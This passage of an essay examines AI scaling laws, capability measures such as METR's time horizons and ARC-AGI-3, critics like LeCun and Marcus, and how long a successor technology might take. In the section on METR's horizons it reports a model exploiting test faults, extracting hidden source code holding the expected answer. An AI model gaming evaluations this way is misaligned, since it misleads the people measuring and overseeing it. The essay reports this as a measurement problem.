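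If the exponent *a* is 0.3, a tenfold increase in parameters halves the second term, because 10<sup>−0.3</sup> is 0.50. An exponent of 0.2 gives a cut of 37 per cent, and 0.4 gives 60 per cent. The third term shrinks in the same way as the amount of text increases. Each further tenfold increase cuts the term by the same percentage, but the absolute reduction is smaller. With an exponent of 0.3, a term that starts at 0.40 falls to 0.20, then 0.10, then 0.05. The third step removes a quarter as much loss as the first but needs a hundred times as many extra parameters.

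Training computation is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so ten times the computation allows only about 3.2 times as much of each. If both exponents are 0.3, both terms fall by 29 per cent. Gundlach and colleagues measured a smaller return in the experiments described in the previous section. With their exponent of 0.093 for transformers, ten times the computation removes 19 per cent of the avoidable loss, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times the computation. But they trained small models, and the largest ones may behave differently.

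Costs in the model by McNerney and colleagues follow a similar power law, in which improvement keeps getting harder but never stops. The scaling law does have a floor, *E*, but it limits how well a language model can predict text and doesn't measure how capable the model will be when its loss reaches *E*.

### From loss to ability

Loss is an average over all the words in a text, and most of them are easy to predict. A few are hard and important, such as the number at the end of a calculation. A model that learns to get these right may solve problems it used to fail, while its loss barely changes.

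Small gains in accuracy can also have large effects on long tasks. If one mistake ruins a task, a model that makes a mistake in 1 per cent of steps has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. Cutting mistakes to 0.5 per cent raises this to 138 steps, and cutting them to 0.25 per cent raises it to 277. Each cut is half the size of the one before, yet the task length doubles each time. Real models can notice and correct some mistakes, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how diminishing returns on one measure can produce exponential growth on another.

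In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of pretraining loss for the company's models. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later. Yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable, so Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the loss had fallen sharply by GPT-6.2.

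Anyone who followed only the loss would have seen a plateau of almost three years and might have concluded that AI had stalled. But the chart has problems. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during this period, which can change the loss even if the model is no better. OpenAI also admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Developers can therefore use a scaling law to forecast a larger model's loss fairly well, but not to predict what the model will be able to do.

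### How fast models have improved

To measure ability more directly, researchers combine many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the pattern of scores to jointly estimate each test's difficulty and each model's ability. Epoch AI compared four measures and found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three, including the index, apparently because of reasoning models. It estimates that the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

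A point on the index has no everyday meaning, so a steady rise doesn't show that each year brings an equally useful gain. The best-known alternative, the time horizon, comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. It estimates the chance that a model completes a task as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>β</sup>)

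where *t* is the time the task takes a person. The model has an even chance when *t* equals *h*, which is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of two hours means that a model completes half of the tasks that take a person two hours. It doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours.

These horizons have grown exponentially. A statistical reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that they double about every 4.3 months. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80 per cent success. By that rule, a rise of 14 points a year also implies a doubling about every 4.3 months. The two measures share some models and kinds of task, so they do not fully confirm each other.

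Anthropic's models may have improved even faster. METR sent four researchers to the company for 11 weeks and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research and saw no strong diminishing returns.

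That last finding would be direct evidence against a nearby limit, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a sceptic thought too much was missing, and that even a METR researcher wanted far more concrete evidence. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano could explain much of the acceleration by faster growth in spending and other inputs. If they are right, Anthropic progressed faster partly because it spent more money and used more of other inputs, and its return on each dollar may still have fallen.

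### Why METR's horizons became hard to read

METR's method needs tasks that are too hard for the best models, and by 2026 it was running out of them. Even in 2025 its results depended on very few hard tasks, and *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60 per cent of tasks of one to two hours, but METR estimated its horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every task of two to four hours and METR fitted its curve to both results.

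In a January note from METR (2026), one of the time-horizon method's main authors warned that people overstate its precision. In March, METR (2026) examined how much its statistical choices affected the results, and correcting a mistake lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May, it attached a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

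Cheating caused a different problem in June, when METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depended heavily on whether METR detected such attempts and how it scored them.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that can do the shorter tasks in this range can usually do the longer ones too. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to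 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

The trend in ability still seems sound, though the minutes and hours on the chart are less reliable. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes, their estimates, after rescaling, were almost identical to METR's. They also warn that tasks longer than those in the present set may not get harder at the same rate.

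METR published new results on 20 November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It had added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially. But models did worse at tasks that required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

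### Tests that models have mastered

Test scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so scores on any test that models eventually master follow an S-curve. The curve flattens because of this limit, and the models may still be improving at the same rate.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went through most of this curve in six months. The test puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle environments and measures how efficiently it learns to solve them. In March 2026 the best score was 0.50 per cent. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the test's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also reports a score of 99.9 per cent with a harness that other developers couldn't use. Only the 62.7 per cent score can be fairly compared with the March one. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, cautioned that even a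 perfect score would not prove general intelligence, since closed puzzles with fixed rules leave out much of the real world.

Mathematics tests also can no longer measure much improvement, because the best models already score close to the maximum. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, was about 5 per cent in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version with 43 problems.

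Progress continued after September. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's own results, in which the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

### The Wharton forecast

In early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school argued that METR's data did not show exponential growth. The team fitted an S-curve to the horizons and found that the curve's inflection point, where growth is fastest, had already passed. It presented the paper, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

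A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, so if the inflection point had passed, horizons could never reach twice the curve's level at that point. On METR's trend, they would reach it in a little over four months, so the forecast was bold. It was also fragile, because the team fitted the curve by minimising errors in hours rather than in proportion to each horizon, which gave a few recent models far more weight than all the early ones.

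The next model that came out landed off the forecast curve, according to Astral Codex Ten.

The paper also contained a second model, which this result doesn't refute. That model treated ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model that comes out of pretraining and one for reasoning. The paper estimated that base ability had passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. The second model's forecast is almost the same as METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, so a new data point in the spring could not show which forecast was right. By July, METR's tasks were too easy to test this. The exponential growth that METR reported in November is evidence against a plateau, at least for tasks with answers that software can check.

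The team wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, and did not claim that its own was rigorous. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* supports the point about fragility. It fitted four reasonable curves to METR's data and found that all four matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

METR has rejected logistic curves because it sees no sign of a slowdown, and because small changes in early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. These are reasons to distrust any particular estimate, but not to think that there is no ceiling.

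The Wharton team also assumed that progress would level off unless researchers found something else as important as reasoning. It left AI experts to estimate the chance of that. Its curves describe only the two components it knew about, so they can't rule out a third.

### Reliability and real work

Most jobs need a success rate well above 50 per cent, and models reach that rate only on much shorter tasks. METR's formula gives an 80 per cent horizon of *h* × 4<sup>−1/β</sup>, which is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon when β is 1 and a tenth when β is 0.6. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, its 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes.

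The gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons shows that models are unreliable, but not that their reliability has stopped improving. METR reports that the two horizons have followed very similar trends. Naam puts the 80 per cent horizon at a few seconds in early 2020 and four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

His stronger evidence comes from work inside AI companies. In September OpenAI published how often its agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) succeeded at its researchers' real tasks between January and July, and Naam read the success rate as flat. Using newer figures, he estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Calculating these horizons from the Epoch index makes them 33 and 41 times as long. He finds that the gap widened between June and October because OpenAI's horizon grew much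 more slowly than it would have on METR's trend.

Some of the gap comes from the way METR times its tasks. Its testers have never seen the problem before, while a researcher at OpenAI already knows the code. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast, which could reduce the gap to a factor of three or four. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and answers that software can check, and real work often has neither.

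OpenAI's update, *Research acceleration* (2026), suggests that AI agents are still improving. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

The two accounts may both be right. Fitting METR's formula to these four rates, and treating the bands as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives the following rough horizons:

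| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, but the 80 per cent horizon hardly grew. The agents completed many more long tasks in October but had become only slightly more dependable on short ones. The lower row is weaker evidence, because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data. It agrees with Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, since he adjusted his figure upwards for faulty tools and badly specified tasks. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have given agents different work as the models improved.

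Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs, 35 per cent when launching them and 25 per cent when writing code for the systems that run finished models. Any practical limit to present methods may therefore come much sooner in some kinds of work than in others. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where software can check the result quickly, and hard to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where it may take years to learn whether the choice was good. METR's first results on judgement fit this pattern, but they are a single measurement and can't show whether judgement is improving.

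### Money, computation and data

In *When will language models be good enough?*, the computer scientist Raffel (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training a model grows about fivefold a year, and leaked documents that put OpenAI's training costs at roughly $10 billion. At that rate, $10 billion would grow to $1.25 trillion in three years. Companies can't sustain this growth for long, whatever the models can do.

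But progress can continue after budgets stop growing. Raffel also cites Epoch AI's estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. If the computation in the largest runs also grows fivefold a year, the combined gain is 14-fold. Without that growth, only the 2.8-fold gain would remain, which is about two fifths of the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale. Even this may be too optimistic. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest efficiency gain increased with scale, so it might shrink if training runs stopped growing.

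A slowdown could come sooner in reinforcement learning. When developers first used it for reasoning, it took a small share of their computation, so they could expand it quickly without buying many more chips. If it used 1 per cent of the total, they could increase it tenfold by moving another 9 per cent to it. A second tenfold increase would require much more computing capacity. *METR Time Horizons* argues on these grounds that progress would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November results don't yet show a slowdown on tasks that software can check, but OpenAI's recent gains in pretraining may have offset one. Naam's figures could be an early sign of a slowdown, or they could result from the kinds of task that researchers chose.

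The scaling law shows why a shortage of text would matter. Suppose a model's limited size and limited training text each add 0.10 to its avoidable loss, and developers can't get any more text. With an exponent of 0.3, ten times as many parameters would cut the avoidable loss from 0.20 to 0.15, and a thousand times as many would cut it to 0.113. No number of parameters could bring it below 0.10. Text would be the bottleneck, like the £20 step in the earlier example of a product made in two steps.

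Developers can get around the shortage of text in two ways. They can choose better text, which reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12 in Patel and Han's experiments, or they can use reinforcement learning, in which models produce their own training material. Reinforcement learning works only if someone supplies problems and a way to check the answers, so developers who use it face a shortage of good problems instead.

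Chips and electricity also limit the pace of scaling. Companies can buy more of both, but factories, power stations and grid connections take years to build. If demand grows faster than supply, the price of computation rises and developers train smaller models than they had planned. This practical limit eases as new plants open. According to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters who model these constraints in detail think scaling can continue at the present rate for another few years.

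### When more ability isn't worth buying

Raffel thinks demand may run out first. He borrows a comparison with aircraft from a talk by the writer Maciej Cegłowski. In the 1960s Boeing considered the 747 less important than the supersonic airliner it was also designing, because people expected aircraft to keep getting faster. Sixty years later airliners still look much like the 747, because more speed wasn't worth the cost.

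Raffel suggests that language models may already be good enough for much of what people ask of them. Someone who wants a taco recipe gains nothing from a model that can solve open problems in mathematics. He cites the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Anthropic's model Fable to fix a small visual bug on a web page. Fable built an elaborate system to run the program and take screenshots, then changed two lines. Raffel thinks a weaker model with the right tools would have done better. He adds that some free models small enough to run on home computers are now nearly as useful for programming as the best commercial models of late 2025.

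If he is right, developers would do best to make good models smaller and cheaper, as engine makers did when they improved airliners' fuel consumption rather than their speed. Some of this is happening. IBTimes UK reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Sol does better than GPT-6 Astra on everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost.

The argument is weaker for the most demanding users. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. In a survey, the median researcher was willing to give up 30 per cent of the team's computation to keep the best agents for three months. These researchers work for the company that makes the agents and don't pay for them, so the figures overstate what an ordinary customer would spend. But they suggest that people whose work is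 hard enough still want better models.

The comparison with supersonic flight also assumes that extra ability becomes less valuable as models improve, just as each doubling of speed saves a traveller less time than the last. This may not be true of a model that fails at a third of a valuable job, because the improvement that finally makes it dependable could be worth more to the buyer than all the earlier ones.

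## Would general intelligence need a different technology?

In a March 2025 survey of 475 specialists by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence, according to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026). That result concerns only scaling, so a respondent in this majority could still expect developers to succeed by adding new training methods and tools to the same kind of network, which would be development rather than replacement. The survey also came too early to reflect most of the progress with reasoning models.

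The best-known critics of language models name a particular ability they think the models lack, which makes their claims easier to test than a general doubt about scaling.

### Predicting the consequences of actions

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models can't reliably predict what their own actions will do. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports his argument that any system needs this ability to act safely and finish its task, in the physical world or on a computer. He proposes a world model, which takes the current state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the result. The system can then compare several actions before choosing one.

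LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion to build world models, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). AMI uses a design called the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A program that predicts a video pixel by pixel has to generate even unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. A JEPA network turns each image into a shorter numerical description, which can leave out those details, and predicts the next description.

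Part of his evidence is that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, but no car can drive itself in all conditions and no robot can do everything a ten-year-old can.

He also makes an argument about data, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* reported at the end of November 2026. Almost all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or very roughly 100 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in

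16,000 × 3,600 × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

through the eyes alone. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

LeCun's comparison counts bytes, which are a poor measure of how much anyone can learn from the data. Most of what a child sees is the same as an instant before, while text repeats itself much less. Children blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still develop human intelligence. They do handle objects and find out what happens, which supports LeCun's point about actions better than his point about data. His conclusion also applies only to training on text, and developers already train models on images and on the results of the models' own actions.

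His claim covers actions on a computer, where the evidence now counts against it. In the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, a model has to discover what its actions do. Infobae reports that the best score with the standard harness rose from 0.5 per cent in March 2026 to 81.2 per cent in November. A model could hardly do this well without some ability to predict the effects of its moves.

*From Tokens to States* (2026) treats language models as a special case of world models, and cites research on chess-playing models trained only on lists of moves. Researchers can work out where the pieces stand from the activity inside these models. But chess and puzzles have fixed rules, unlike a street, and LeCun can still point to a large gap in robots and cars, though a definition of general intelligence that covers only intellectual work doesn't require a machine to drive.

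LeCun's statements vary in strength. In June he conceded that better language models could be one way forward, but "kind of a slow way". Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that a month later LeCun told an audience in Paris that language models would not lead to real intelligence.

If JEPA succeeds, whether it counts as a replacement will depend on the level of description. It would replace text prediction as the basis of training, but it would still be a neural network, and the JEPA models Meta published were built from transformers.

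### Rules around the network

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thinks neural networks can't reliably reason with symbols, meaning explicit rules like those of arithmetic or a computer program. A network produces what is plausible given its training, which may be false. Belle and Marcus argue for combining networks with symbols in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026). If they are right, a purely neural system should keep making mistakes on tasks that a short program does perfectly, however large it gets.

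OpenAI had a case of this in August 2024, when it wanted a model to give every answer in an exact format. Training alone produced the right format in 93 per cent of a set of tests, and adding a rule that blocked any other output raised this to 100 per cent.

In a November 2026 interview, Marcus said that AI companies have been surrounding their models with conventional programming since late 2023 but don't want to admit it. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the assistant's source code, which has more than 500,000 lines. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4 per cent of the code is infrastructure around a simple loop that carries out the actions the model specifies. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus attributes Claude Code's success to the combination of a model with conventional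 programming, not to scaling.

The number of lines of code doesn't show which part of a system does the reasoning. The rules in the expert systems of the 1980s contained a specialist's knowledge, whereas in Claude Code the model supplies the knowledge, as Infobae points out, and the rules manage permissions, tools and memory. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July that his team deletes instructions and code that each new model makes unnecessary. Apart from the visual interface, most of what remains is security, permissions and automatic checks.

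Scores on ARC-AGI-3 help separate the model's contribution from that of the surrounding software. The ARC Prize Foundation uses a standard harness and another adapted to the memory features that each developer designed for its model.

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79.3% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.9% | 99.1% |

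With the adapted harness, Claude Fable 5.2 recovers almost 90% of the points it had missed, and the other two models recover nearly all of theirs. However, these harnesses mainly help a model remember, so the gain is weak evidence about symbolic reasoning. The models also improved greatly with the standard harness alone.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, a self-published paper by Case and Danger, describes a more direct test of Marcus's idea. They wrote a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to explain a puzzle. It solved 13 per cent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the series, at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.5 per cent on the contest's own puzzles, and they report that the combination did better than either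 part alone. This is some evidence that symbols add something, although combining two different neural networks often improves results too.

Marcus describes symbolic AI as just computer programming. By that definition his prediction has come true, through software that developers added to their existing models. But he calls these additions "patches" and says the field must start from scratch. He considers Claude Code the biggest advance since the language model because it is a hybrid, which is hard to reconcile with his view that it also shows such hybrids are inadequate.

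### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to the source of language models' knowledge. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by David Silver and Sutton for the concern that models can't learn anything beyond current human knowledge without interacting with an environment.

Reinforcement learning has weakened this barrier. A model that practises on problems with checkable answers can find solutions nobody wrote down for it, and some models now solve open problems in mathematics. But people still choose the problems and build the environments. The practice also ends before the model goes on sale, whereas an animal learns from whatever happens to it throughout its life.

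Sutton and Marcus agree that current AI is missing something, but they give developers nearly opposite advice about what to build next. In 2019 Sutton observed that methods that can use more computation tend to beat methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of the problem, which he called the bitter lesson. Marcus wants developers to add explicit rules.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik argue that the barrier is that AI models learn "essentially *nothing*" after release. If conditions change, experts have to collect new data and train the model again. Real life keeps producing cases that were not in the training data, so a bigger training set can't solve the problem for good. If they are right, a model, unlike a new employee, should be no better at a job after six months than on the first day.

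Present systems partly get around this. A model can use new information in the text it is reading, and a harness can save notes for later. The scores in the table suggest that memory outside the network helps a great deal, but notes preserve facts better than skills.

Dupoux and colleagues propose a design with three parts. System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting, and System M controls when each is used and which data to learn from. They include GPT among their examples of System A and reinforcement learning among those of System B, so the least familiar part is System M, which would automate decisions that engineers now make by hand. This would greatly change how AI systems learn, but much of the existing technology would remain as components.

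A developer could also keep adjusting a transformer's parameters after release, since nothing in the design prevents it. It is hard to do this without damaging what the model already knows, and to check the safety of a model that changes every day. These are serious obstacles, but nobody has shown that they are permanent.

How much this barrier matters depends on how general intelligence is defined. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes definitions that require a system to do many tasks from those that require it to learn them. A model with fixed parameters might meet the first kind of definition if its training covered enough tasks, but it would have much more trouble meeting the second.

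Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues would prefer to give up general intelligence as a goal and build specialists that adapt quickly. One of their arguments is the "no free lunch" theorem, which says roughly that no algorithm beats the others when averaged over every possible problem. But most of these problems have no pattern, and nobody needs to solve them. The problems people work on have a lot in common, so the theorem doesn't rule out one system that does most human intellectual work.

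### Small steps and new designs

Another argument for a replacement is that engineers can't get from one design to a very different one through small improvements. Training does work this way. Each small change to a model's parameters tends to make the model slightly better, and enough of them can turn a set of random numbers into a program that translates German. But nobody arrived at the aeroplane by adjusting a carriage a little at a time, because most of the machines in between would have been useless. On this view, if general intelligence needs an architecture very different from the transformer, engineers won't reach it by improving the transformer.

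The history of language models supports this only in part. Even the change from the LSTM to the transformer took several steps. In 2014 researchers added attention to recurrent translation networks so that the networks could look back at the original sentence. Other researchers then used attention to relate the words of a single text to one another. The transformer dropped the recurrent part. These steps were much larger than training steps, but each design along the way was useful, as were the steamships that still carried sails.

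Since then most changes have been smaller. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, programmers cut the time 15-fold with 21 innovations, an average speed-up of about 14 per cent each (15<sup>1/21</sup> = 1.14). The innovations affected almost every part of the model. The change from phrase-based to neural translation fits the argument better, because a single network replaced the old tables of phrases.

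A new design also doesn't have to bring a jump in performance. Early cars were only a little better than horses, and the first neural translators were worse than the systems they later replaced. A new design often performs poorly at first, and people adopt it once it becomes slightly better than the old one. This is one reason such switches are hard to see on a graph of performance.

The argument is right that replacements come from separate lines of development. Cars did not descend from horses, and a successor to the language model might come from research that few people now follow. But this doesn't show that a successor is necessary. Reasoning models gained a new ability through further training of the same kind of network. Training can search through an enormous number of programs that a transformer can run, so one of them may have general intelligence. Nobody knows whether one does,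 or whether training could find it at an affordable cost.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, made a more basic objection to counting early success as progress. Someone who climbs a tree gets measurably closer to the moon, but can never reach it by climbing further. Similarly, a model's test scores might keep rising without the model ever reaching general intelligence.

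Dreyfus mainly criticized the hand-written programs of his day, and he was largely right that they would not lead to general intelligence. He was less accurate about particular tasks. In 1965 he remarked that no program could play even amateur chess, and two years later he lost a game to a chess program.

His comparison doesn't explain how to tell whether an approach will fall short. We know that climbing a tree won't get us to the moon because the tallest trees are about 100 metres high and the moon is about 384,000 kilometres away. In AI, nobody knows how far current methods can go or how far away the goal is. The best available substitute for those measurements is to check whether progress on the tasks that developers train on carries over to other kinds of work, and so far the results are mixed. Agents have improved at long programming tasks, but METR's staff found none of the models'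 new test designs useful.

### Barriers that fell

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects new methods to be much less important. In February 2026, according to Infobae, he restated a 2017 hypothesis that clever techniques matter little compared with computation, data and the length of training.

Supporters of this view can point to many barriers that did not last. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, and language models have improved greatly since then. He can reply that he meant deep learning alone, and that developers have added other things. ARC-AGI-3 is harder for the critics to explain, because its designers built it to be too hard for the models of early 2026, and eight months later a model scored over 80 per cent without a special harness.

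Yet a list of barriers that AI has overcome is a biased sample. Researchers like tests that software can score, and reinforcement learning works best on those same tasks. Tests such as completing a university degree, or finding and finishing jobs on a freelance website, take a long time and need human judges, so people seldom run them. A machine may also pass a test without having the ability that the test was supposed to require, as happened with chess, which once seemed to demand general intelligence.

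In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng argues that training on the public web made language models far more general than earlier AI, but that progress became more laborious after developers had used most of that text. To make a model good at one programming language or one area of medicine, they collect and clean relevant data. To teach it to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments for it to practise in. People generalise much further from much less practice. Ng thinks a breakthrough might remove the need for this work. Without one, he expects many more years of effort, but also continued rapid progress.

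How far training on specific tasks can go depends on how many separate skills there are. Suppose the world's work consists of a million kinds of task, and the *n*th most common kind comes up 1/*n* as often as the most common one. Training a model on the thousand most common kinds would then cover 52 per cent of the work. Ten thousand kinds would cover 68 per cent and a hundred thousand would cover 84 per cent, so each additional 16 percentage points requires ten times as many training environments.

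This case is unfavourable because it assumes that practice on one task never helps with another. Ng believes it helps to a limited degree. Piecemeal development could cover most intellectual work if practice on one task helps a lot with others, but if it helps only a little, the cost would rise until developers had a strong reason to look for a method that learns more like a person.

### Why nobody can calculate the ceiling

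An engineer can calculate the maximum efficiency of a heat engine from the two temperatures it operates between. Engineers in 1930 could calculate how fast an aircraft could fly before its propeller tips reached the speed of sound. No comparable calculation exists for intelligence, which has no agreed unit, and no known law connects the size of a network to the hardest problem it can solve.

LeCun's nearest equivalent to the propeller calculation applies the arithmetic of mistakes on long tasks, described in the previous section, to single tokens. If each token has a chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens contains no mistake is

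P(correct) = (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each token independently has a 1 per cent chance of error (*e*), an answer of 500 tokens would be correct less than 1 per cent of the time. Goldfeder and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that such models are unreliable on long tasks.

But if a model notices and corrects nine mistakes out of ten, the effective error rate drops to 0.1 per cent and the chance of a correct answer rises to 61 per cent. A harness can help by running a program's tests before accepting the model's work. The value of *e* also changes with training, much like the lens aperture that experts mistook for a fixed limit in early forecasts for optical lithography. A world model that predicts one state after another can accumulate errors too, so the formula gives no clear reason to switch to one.

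The theory of computation doesn't set a limit on what neural networks can do either. A neural network with enough external memory can in principle carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. Any limits on present methods are therefore likely to be practical, set by the cost of training and running the network. The histories of steam and lithography show that such limits are hard to predict and can change.

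Engineers know that human-level intelligence is physically possible, because human brains have it. People who wanted to build flying machines similarly knew from birds that something heavier than air could fly. But birds didn't show that a machine had to flap its wings, and the brain likewise doesn't show which features of its design an artificial system would need.

Engineers can also combine old and new parts more easily in software than in engines. A locomotive with both a boiler and a diesel engine would have to haul the weight of both. A language model can call a calculator, a database or a separate world model without this added weight, though connecting them still takes work. Engineers are therefore more likely to add a missing ability to present AI systems than they were to add a diesel engine to a steam locomotive.

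Unlike a steam locomotive, which could not help design the diesel, an AI system can also take part in the search for its own successor. Agents already write code and run experiments for AI researchers. Present methods could therefore fall short of general intelligence and still help people find a method that achieves it.

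## If a different technology were needed, how long would the switch take?

The turbojet took about thirty years from Whittle's patent application to replace the piston engine on large airliners. Somebody had to find the new method, engineers had to develop it until it beat the old one, and only then could it spread. If present AI methods fall short of general intelligence, their successor will face the same three delays.

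### Finding a new method

In May 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated the first delay. He was answering people who conclude that general intelligence must be far away because language models can never reach it. He accepted their premise about language models for the sake of argument and asked how soon somebody might make the discovery they think is missing.

How long the switch would take depends on how big a discovery it requires. Alexander thinks a successor will almost certainly be a neural network, because the human brain is one. LeCun would keep deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) but replace language models, which would require a change about as large as the transformer of 2017. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, and that might require a change as large as deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to 2010.

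Alexander then applies Lindy's law. For a wait that has already lasted *a* years, the law gives a one-in-four chance that it ends within another *a* / 3 years, an even chance that it ends within another *a* years, and a one-in-ten chance that it lasts more than another 9*a* years. The table gives his two cases and applies the same rule to two other entries in his list of landmark discoveries.

| A change as large as | Year | One-in-four chance within | Even chance within | One-in-ten chance of more than |
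|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 2024 | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |
| The transformer | 2017 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Deep learning | 2010 | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |
| The multi-layer network | 1967 | 20 years | 59 years | 531 years |

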